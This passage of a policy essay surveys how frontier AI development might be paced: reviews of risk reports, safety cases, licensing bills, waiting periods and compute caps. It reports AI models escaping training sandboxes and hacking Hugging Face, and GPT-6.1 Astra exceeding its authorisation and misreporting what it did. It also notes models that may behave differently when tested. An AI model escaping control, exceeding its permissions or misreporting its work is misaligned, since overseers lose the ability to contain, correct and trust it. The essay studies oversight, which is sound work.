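- **Alignment:** the model could cause harm but is unlikely to try.

An inability argument is the easiest to test, but it stops holding as models improve. A developer then has to show that its controls work or that the model is aligned. Both are harder to show for a model that may recognise tests and behave differently during them.

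METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of safeguards and alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

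METR's review supports Anthropic's decision not to pause that summer but undermines the reason Anthropic gave. Anthropic cited its safeguards, whereas METR found that most of the reassurance came from the models' limited capabilities. If METR is right, the case for not pausing will weaken with each more capable model unless the safeguards improve at least as fast.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

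OpenAI's improved security failed within a month. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 26 September that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were not enough to prevent another break-out the weekend before. The model had used a configuration mistake to get brief, limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters story, dates the incident to 2 September. On either date, it happened soon after OpenAI had decided that its training systems were safe enough to restart the large run.

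OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training and testing to offline environments and had its strongest models search for ways out of them. Three weeks after the restart, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Each round of checking has found problems that the last one missed, so checking is worthwhile, but a developer that resumes training after any one round may well have missed some.

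During that halt OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. But OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala). It was less likely to stay within what it was authorised to do and less accurate in reporting what it had done, and both faults matter more when nobody is supervising the model.

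The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This bar was different in kind from the Critical threshold, because the evaluations Jain cited measured how the model behaved, while the Critical threshold concerns what a model can do. Comparing a new model with the previous one can stop a company from releasing a less safe model, but it cannot show that the previous model was safe enough.

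OpenAI probably gave up less here than it would have by withholding Astra permanently, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale. It also continued capability work. Davis (2026), summarising a *Wall Street Journal* report, writes that OpenAI planned to use the same base model for further research.

Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but called for independent oversight of such decisions. Barez also warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the tests it failed without fixing the underlying fault, so the developer needs evidence from outside those tests.

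OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), within about two months of shelving GPT-6.1. OpenAI ended its hold when this successor met its standards, so GPT-6.1 never had to meet them. If a developer trains enough candidates and releases the first one that passes, some will pass by luck or because they are good at tests. New tests for each candidate would reduce this risk.

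### The dispute over safety cases

The strictest version of the conditional position would take the decision away from the developer. Alek Westover of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it "safety-case-based pacing". Before deploying a model, a company would have to argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were unconvinced, the company would have to halt development until it answered their concerns. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), Westover argues against relying on this approach.

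One objection is that such a stop comes too late. Westover imagines a perfect device that predicts whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. A company that stopped only when the device gave a warning would still be making discoveries that a hostile government could steal and use, and a thief could take a dangerous model before anyone deployed it. Stopping also takes time. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, which is unwise even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be slower than expected.

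A promise to stop later is also harder for rivals to believe than a costly stop now. A stop without notice leaves countries little time to negotiate. Westover adds that if bad results could shut down companies' work, they would have a reason not to release models or try them on tasks where they might misbehave.

The July break-out supports the claim about timing, since the harm came from models in testing. But it is mainly an argument against safety cases that a company makes only before deployment. OpenAI now requires evidence of alignment throughout training, and an auditor could require it too. That would not address the worry about stolen research, which would need a separate security standard.

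Westover's other main objection is that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on loose judgement while companies pressed them to approve. Westover thinks companies would probably continue to act dangerously, but with the auditors' approval. Without clear principles, auditors could also favour one company over another.

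METR's review is good evidence for the first half of this claim, because even a sympathetic expert reader of a long report could not find a strong argument based on alignment or control. The evidence on pressure is mixed. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to finding that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, and another model got onto the internet in September. But OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its launch, when it had strong commercial reasons to find the results acceptable, and METR publicly criticised Anthropic's report. Neither example shows what an auditor would do if a refusal meant shutting down a large company's research for a year.

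Defenders of the conditional approach reply that a fixed slowdown ignores the actual risk. A six-month rule, for example, would delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. According to Axios, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that pacing is about companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety bars, by choice or because they have to, rather than about a fixed delay. A conditional rule also rewards good safety work, since a developer that finishes it early can continue sooner.

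Westover accepts that risk assessment should help set the pace, and lists the possibility of delaying models for too long as one of the lesser drawbacks of safety cases. The disagreement is over what to do while the assessments are poor. Westover would start with limits that don't require judging a particular model, such as a ban on using models less than six months old in AI research, while developing a science of risk assessment.

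The case for a conditional stop is stronger when tests are better, because a good test identifies dangerous models without holding back safe ones. Passing the tests available in 2026 is weak evidence that a model is safe, but failing them is fairly strong evidence that it is dangerous, as it was for GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers therefore have more reason to extend a hold when a model reaches a danger threshold than to end one because a model stays below it. For example, a developer could hold every model for a minimum period and still have to make a safety case when that period ends.

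## Government approval and phased licences

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough, and Anthropic decides when its own classifiers are good enough. Under a licensing regime, a public authority would make these decisions, and a developer would need its permission before moving a model to the next stage.

The main argument for licensing is that a developer doesn't bear the full cost of a mistake. Suppose that waiting another month before releasing a model would cost a company $100 million in sales and its customers $100 million in benefits, but would remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of damage. The wait would save society an expected $500 million, 2.5 times what it costs. But if the company expects to pay for only $1 billion of the damage, the wait would save it just $50 million, so it releases the model even if it has estimated the risk correctly.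 Making companies pay for all the harm they cause would help, but no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

Events in the summer of 2026 made this argument more popular. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate to ask for binding government-set safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, "both internally and externally". They pointed to models that had escaped human oversight and complained that companies had not been fully open about it.

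### Two kinds of licence

OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described how licensing might work. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author endorsed every claim.

Anderljung and colleagues argue that frontier models need special rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and abilities spread quickly to other developers. They would start with safety standards and reporting duties, and add licences only for the riskiest work if other methods looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers more than the danger justified.

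A deployment licence would permit a company to release a model widely, as long as the company met the standards. A development licence would permit the company to train the model. Anderljung and colleagues see a case for both, because thieves can steal a model before release, and staff and hired testers use it before the public does. A company might also never release a model, but sell things it invents with it. To get a development licence, a company might have to protect its models against theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

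The assessed risk of a finished model would determine what its developer may do with it. A chatbot that answers school biology questions would face no extra restrictions. An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself would stay unreleased, and its developer should consider deleting it. Between these extremes, a model that helps to design vaccines but could also help someone evade them might go to vetted users under close monitoring. If the tests were inconclusive, the developer could release the model with some restrictions and lift them after perhaps 12 months without signs of severe risk. This last option uses release as part of the test, so it suits only models whose worst plausible failures would be tolerable.

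### A regime in stages

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes special scrutiny for training runs that use more than 10^26 computing operations. Belfield would prefer a trigger based on what a model can do, but people often learn that only after training. Most of the rules would start as reporting requirements, which governments could turn into permission requirements as the risks grow.

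The table combines Belfield's stages with the safety standards that Anderljung and colleagues suggest.

| Stage | What the developer does | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Reports the planned run; later, submits a risk assessment and waits for approval | Outside assessors, and later a regulator | The run does not start |
| During training | Guards the weights, reports its use of chips and tests partly trained versions | Data-centre auditors and outside testers | The run stops, and the company may face penalties |
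| Before internal deployment | Tests the model for dangerous abilities and for whether people can control it | The developer, with outside experts | Further experiments need great caution and perhaps a regulator's approval |
| Before release | Gives testers access to the model, perhaps including its weights | Government AI institutes and other independent testers | The regulator asks for more tests, safeguards or training |
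| After release | Watches for new abilities and repeats the risk assessment | The developer, with outside experts | The developer tightens its restrictions |

A regulator also has to detect unreported training runs. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips in a data centre. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing. Governments could also bar companies that break the rules from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips, which would hurt them more than most fines.

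Internal deployment is the weakest part of this design. Belfield doesn't require separate approval for it, and Anderljung and colleagues leave much of the checking to the developer. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before any partner received it. If approval is required only at release, a company could use an unapproved model for months to help build the next one.

### Drugs, aircraft and AI models

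Supporters often compare licensing with the approval of new drugs. Anderljung and colleagues make this comparison for deployment licences, since a company may sell a drug only after proper testing. For development licences they cite experimental aircraft, which in the United States need a special certificate before they can fly and are then subject to operating restrictions. Belfield mentions rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments, which also need advance approval.

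The comparison with drugs fails in several ways. An untested drug mostly endangers the people who take it, so keeping it off the market protects nearly everyone, but a model can do damage from inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they hacked Hugging Face. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, and the molecule then stays the same, while people use a single AI model for many purposes and its developer keeps upgrading it.

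Drug regulators can also rely on randomised trials, a mature method, and a drug can't behave better because it is being tested, as an AI model might. Anderljung and colleagues conceded in 2023 that tests for dangerous abilities were at an early stage and that tests of controllability might prove harder. METR's doubts about Anthropic's evidence suggest that the problem of testing controllability remained unsolved in October 2026. Finally, drug trials usually take years, and a model held back that long would be obsolete by its release.

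The aircraft comparison fits the earlier stages better because it treats the experiment itself as a hazard. But an aviation authority can send a test flight over empty land. OpenAI tried to isolate its models in a similar way, and they got out in July and again in September.

### American practice in 2026

In 2026, the US government began to influence the release of AI models without a licensing law. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

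Developers could then volunteer to have a model assessed and, if it was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They could also choose those partners together with the government. The 30 days end when the first partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. LaCasse reports in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* that an unsigned earlier draft allowed 90 days.

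Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US drug regulator. But the signed order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the order still creates a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need. However, the benchmark covers only hacking, so a model could pass it and still help someone make a biological weapon or deceive its own developer.

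Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and the worst version of licensing. It also noted that Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

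Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal outlet Lawfare, and argues the point at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, but together the steps let the government set the standards, choose the early users and decide when the public gets a model. OpenAI agreed to a request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview.

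The government has a weak legal basis for enforcing those requests. Just Security argues that it could lawfully require approval only under an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress. Export controls are a poor substitute. A Harvard Law Review blog essay notes that the Commerce Department has said that "potential access" to controlled information does not count as releasing it. In May 2025 the department also rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its list of controlled items.

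Conner is right about the effect, at least for these two companies. But a normal licence also has published conditions, and nobody outside the government can say which conditions GPT-5.6 met on 8 July but not on 26 June. The episode shows that the US government can delay a release within days, but it gives little evidence on whether approval makes models safer. Both interventions also came late, when the companies' staff already had the models and could use them in research.

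The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered. That month the White House also set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

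### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to replace this improvised system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing programme and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who does the testing and how early the government can step in.

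| Proposal | Who tests | When the government can block a model |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | When it finds a model dangerous; the bill sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Before release, because every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft), Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal deployment or release; it can also limit the pace of development |

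MONITOR is the closest to a deployment licence. The company has to obtain approval before release, so the model stays unreleased if the regulator is slow or unsure. Under FRONTIER the government has to act to stop a release, so uncertainty makes release more likely. FRONTIER could still affect a model before its release date. The Foundation for American Innovation noted that the original July version allowed the government to suspend a model's development as well as its deployment.

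SAFE AI is the only one of the three that would require approval before internal deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow or how much they put into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

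SAFE AI's drawback is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the bill became law in January 2027, its testing regime would begin in mid-2028, a long delay given that Anthropic announced four versions of Mythos between April and November 2026. For the first 18 months, SAFE AI would work much like the interventions of June 2026, though with a clear legal basis.

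The European Union's AI Act does not require approval at any stage. Most of its duties for general-purpose models apply once a developer puts a model on the EU market. The developer of a very large model must notify the European Commission earlier, within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission can restrict or recall a model after it is on the market.

### Objections and replies

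Opponents of licensing can point to 2026 as a warning about secret or arbitrary decisions. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model but refuses it to the Democrats, or that holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family has invested. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so political influence on the June controls is hard to rule out. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration could extract concessions from a company whose revenue depends on approval, and that these could eventually include limits on speech.

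Conner replies that Congress should write the rules and give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test questions secret but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether the rules apply to them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) would add free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

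These changes would largely solve the problem of secrecy but would do less to reduce the government's leverage. A company that wins its appeal after six months has lost much of the model's commercial life, so it may prefer to give in. Approving models automatically after a deadline would weaken that pressure, at the risk of releasing models the regulator has not finished checking.

A second worry is that licences protect large companies. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that a licensing regime is likely to become a "competitive moat" that shuts out newcomers. Anderljung and colleagues agree that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply. Belfield answers that a computing threshold would limit licensing to the few companies that can afford a frontier training run, and that checks would add little to the cost of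 a run. The original FRONTIER Act varied its duties with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further and propose regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models.

Exempting small developers works only as long as dangerous models need large budgets. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power, and Belfield acknowledges that major algorithmic advances would weaken the whole scheme. Belfield also expects the compute threshold to rise over time so that it still covers only a few systems, but if algorithms improve quickly, regulators may have to lower it for safety. A threshold based on measured abilities, like the one in the June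 order, avoids this problem, but regulators can't use it to decide in advance which training runs to inspect.

Regulators may also lack the skill to judge what companies show them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator who knows much less than the industry may end up serving it. They recommend hiring more experts, using independent advice and making officials wait before they take jobs with the companies they regulated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's proposal to strengthen CAISI by making it the government's main institution for testing frontier models and for measuring recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones.

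FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verifiers instead. In a statement supporting FRONTIER, published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, head of the organisation Fathom, argued that AI moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of accountable verifiers would cope better. Such a market could recruit experts a government can't afford. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, the lenient ones will get more work, so the regulator would still need enough skill to check the verifiers. Much of a phased regime demands less expertise, because an official can confirm that a company reported a training run or met a security standard without being able to judge whether the model is aligned.

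The last common objection is that approval delays useful models. RANE argues that the 2026 restrictions threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Anderljung and colleagues worry that badly designed rules could also burden safety research. Regulators may also be too cautious, because the public blames them for accidents they allowed but seldom for benefits they delayed.

Supporters can reply that the wait before GPT-5.6's broad launch was only 12 days, while Anthropic chose to keep Mythos-class models from the public for nine weeks. Rules that sort models by risk would also let most through quickly. But 12 days leaves little time for new safety work. If a licence required convincing evidence that a highly capable model was aligned, the wait could be far longer.

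## Fixed waiting periods and limits on research computing

A regulator who has to decide whether a model is aligned may take months and still get it wrong. Fixed limits don't require that decision, because they slow capability work by a set amount whether or not anyone thinks a particular model is dangerous, much as a speed limit applies to good and bad drivers alike.

The case for fixed limits rests on the poor state of risk assessment. People who disagree about a safety case can still agree on the day a model finished training, or on how many of a company's chips were used for capability research. Slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping them, is usually called pacing. It also appeals to some opponents of strict safety rules. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) points out that slower progress gives institutions and the defenders of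 computer systems time to react, which could reduce the need for other interventions.

### Four ways to slow research

A waiting period starts when a company finishes training a model. Staff can test the model and use it in safety research, but they can't use it to write code, run experiments or produce training data for later models. Capability research continues with older models. When the period ends, staff can use the new model in capability research too. The next model has its own waiting period.

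A limit on the age of research tools has nearly the same effect. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a six-month "lag" as a rule that a company may do AI research only with models at least six months old, or with newer ones that are no more capable. It also describes a "freeze", which bars every model above a chosen level of ability from AI research. Research tools keep improving under a lag, only later, while under a freeze they stop improving until someone raises the level. Enforcing a freeze also requires measuring models' ability. Either rule can cover a company's own use alone or release to customers too. If it covers only internal use, a rival's researchers might buy access to a model that its makers are not yet allowed to use for the same work.

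A narrower rule could bar only the leading company from using its best model for frontier research. This would stop a leader from turning a small advantage into a permanent one, while placing no burden on the other companies. But it would slow the frontier only until the runner-up caught up, which may not take long. Someone would also have to rank the companies, and a company near the top would have a reason to understate what its best model can do.

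A computing cap limits the resources for capability research instead of the tools. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the AI Futures Project's version. A company adds up the time its chips spend on each activity, works out what share goes to capability research, and keeps that share below a ceiling. The chips stay on, and the company moves them to other work. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with a made-up company:

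| Use of computing | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer data that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that adds little or no capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The simplest measure is for a company to delay pretraining its next model. Meanwhile, it continues its research and keeps improving and selling its existing models.

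### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower capability gains so that "risk prevention has time to keep up". Anthropic published a roadmap in October that treated the speed of research as a policy question separate from the safeguards on any particular model, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026). In the essay of 30 November, which also announced the hold on general releases described earlier, Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier.

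*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal for a speed limit in the form of a waiting period. Amodei describes AI's role in AI research as a spectrum. For years, models have done routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the far end, a model would build its successor without any human intervention or understanding, which no model can do yet but which Amodei thinks may soon be possible. To draw a line between these extremes, the law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could help to improve later ones. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

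Anthropic is trying a shorter wait itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. This wait is far longer than the 24 hours Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its staff, but it restricts only capability research. The two weeks give testers a chance to find hidden faults before the model can pass them on to its successor.

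The delay of at least six weeks described earlier moved the pretraining of the company's next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph announcing the delay, which confirms that it applies to training, not to a release. Amodei writes that no security incident prompted the delay. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

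Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the more than 100 employees Anthropic reassigned to safety work came from the teams working on reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models).

One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was a real sacrifice, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to spend the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public deception. Outsiders would need Anthropic's earlier schedule and its computing records to settle the question. The staff transfers are harder to dismiss, because the capability teams lose people whatever the schedule was.

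### How much time each measure would gain

The AI Futures Project has used a model of how AI speeds up AI research to estimate the delay from each of these measures. The estimates below are Lifland's, except the one for the computing cap, which comes from the blog version of Larsen and Dean's (2026) proposal.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 months |
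| Wait of 60 to 90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Wait of 14 days | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| One six-week delay of pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Computing cap of 15% | The "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of AI-driven gains | About a year |

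The 14-day wait gains one to two times its own length, while the six-week delay gains only about 5 to 7% of its length. Lifland notes that a company keeps doing research while it delays a pretraining run. It can use the weeks to improve its methods, so the postponed run produces a better AI model than the original would have. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

The estimates depend on generous assumptions. For the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. But Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could make many modest upgrades without waiting. The 14-day estimate assumes Anthropic keeps to the wait for as long as AI research continues to accelerate, but the company has promised only an experiment. Lifland's figures are also medians of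 wide distributions. Half of the simulated delays were shorter than the stated figure, and some were much longer. The estimates are more useful for ranking the measures than for predicting a date.

An example with invented numbers shows why a repeated wait gains more than a single pause. Suppose each new model takes eight months of research at today's speed and doubles the speed of research once researchers can use it. Suppose also that a two-month wait applies to every new model.

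| Model | Months to build without a wait | Months to build with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 8 |
| Second | 4 | 5 |
| Third | 2 | 3 |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **15** | **18** |

Researchers building the second model work at the old speed for two months and finish a quarter of the work. They do the rest at double speed, which takes three months. Each two-month wait adds only one month because researchers can keep using the older model in the meantime. By the fourth model, the waits have added three months. If the company instead stopped all its research once, for six weeks, the fourth model would arrive after 16.5 months. If it delayed only a training run, the fourth model would arrive even sooner.

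In the illustration, the wait also has more effect as research speeds up. It adds a quarter to the time needed for the second model but doubles the time needed for the fourth. Supporters want a limit that works this way because they worry most about the period when AI does most of the research.

A computing cap works differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for progress in AI software:

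progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

Here *L* is the research labour of people and AI models, and *C* is the computing power that runs their experiments. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical company, a 15% cap would reduce *C* to 23% of its former level and, with the same labour, immediately slow progress to about 51% of its former speed. A waiting period that held back a new model able to double the research labour would reduce progress to 68% of what it would have been, and only until the period ended. This helps to explain why the AI Futures Project expects so much more from the cap.

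But a percentage cap weakens as a company buys more chips. Once the same company had 4.4 times as much computing in total, 15% of it would match what the company used for capability research before the cap. A cap therefore gives a large slowdown immediately, while a lag has a more lasting effect. elifland and romeo rate the cap as about as good as the lag or slightly better, but politics aside, they would combine the two.

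The ranking also depends on how much AI contributes to research, which is hard to measure even from inside a company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but both METR's and Anthropic's researchers remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research over the past year to AI. Tadepalli argues that the true share is below 50%, because the company had good reason to give its faster researchers more computing for their experiments. If so, limits on research computing would slow progress more than METR's figure implies, and keeping the newest model out of research would slow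 it less.

How a company uses the time and chips also matters. Dean and Larsen's company moves most of the freed computing to customers and only a small part to safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model in which a regulator can take computing for safety research from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, while taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability but means customers get better models later.

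In the baseline version of Gan's model, taking computing for safety research from customers, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best tested rule that also cuts capability research. The probabilities are inputs and outputs of a model, not forecasts, and the result assumes that more computing for safety research reliably reduces the danger. Still, it weakens the argument that capability research must slow to free computing for safety work. The stronger argument for slowing is that some safety problems take calendar time to solve, however many chips a company devotes to them.

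### Measuring the pace

A freeze, or a rule for models that "advance the frontier", requires a measure of progress, whereas a simple wait requires little more than a start and end date. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure based on pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, often expressed as perplexity. Pretraining loss can still measure progress after models get every answer right on tests of mathematics or hacking.

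*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal for developers to agree on a level of loss, along with other measurements, and not train past it until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear once log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure falls to between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know which ones.

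Models may cross that range quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same unseen part of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Getting from 0.70 to 0.68 would take models 11 months at the old rate but less than seven weeks at the new one, which is shorter than the wait Amodei wants Congress to require.

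Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it predicts a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Companies could also use the wait to find better ways to train, and then make a larger jump once the limit rose.

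Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If the first splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second into 1,200, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.58, and the second appears to be far past a limit that the first has only just reached. Measuring loss per word or per character would correct this, but only if the companies also tested their models on the same text.

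A company could cheat more directly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, and so stay within the limit. Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss would do some good, but less than other methods of pacing.

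Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests tracking several measures at once. It reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. These figures are a better guide to the danger of runaway progress than loss is, though they depend on what the company chooses to count.

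### Checking that companies comply

An auditor can't confirm a waiting period from the training dates alone. A company could copy a new model to computers that nobody monitors and use it there for the forbidden research. For this reason Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every limit on research, including a delay in internal use, depends on audited records of computing. Dean and Larsen describe how such records would work:

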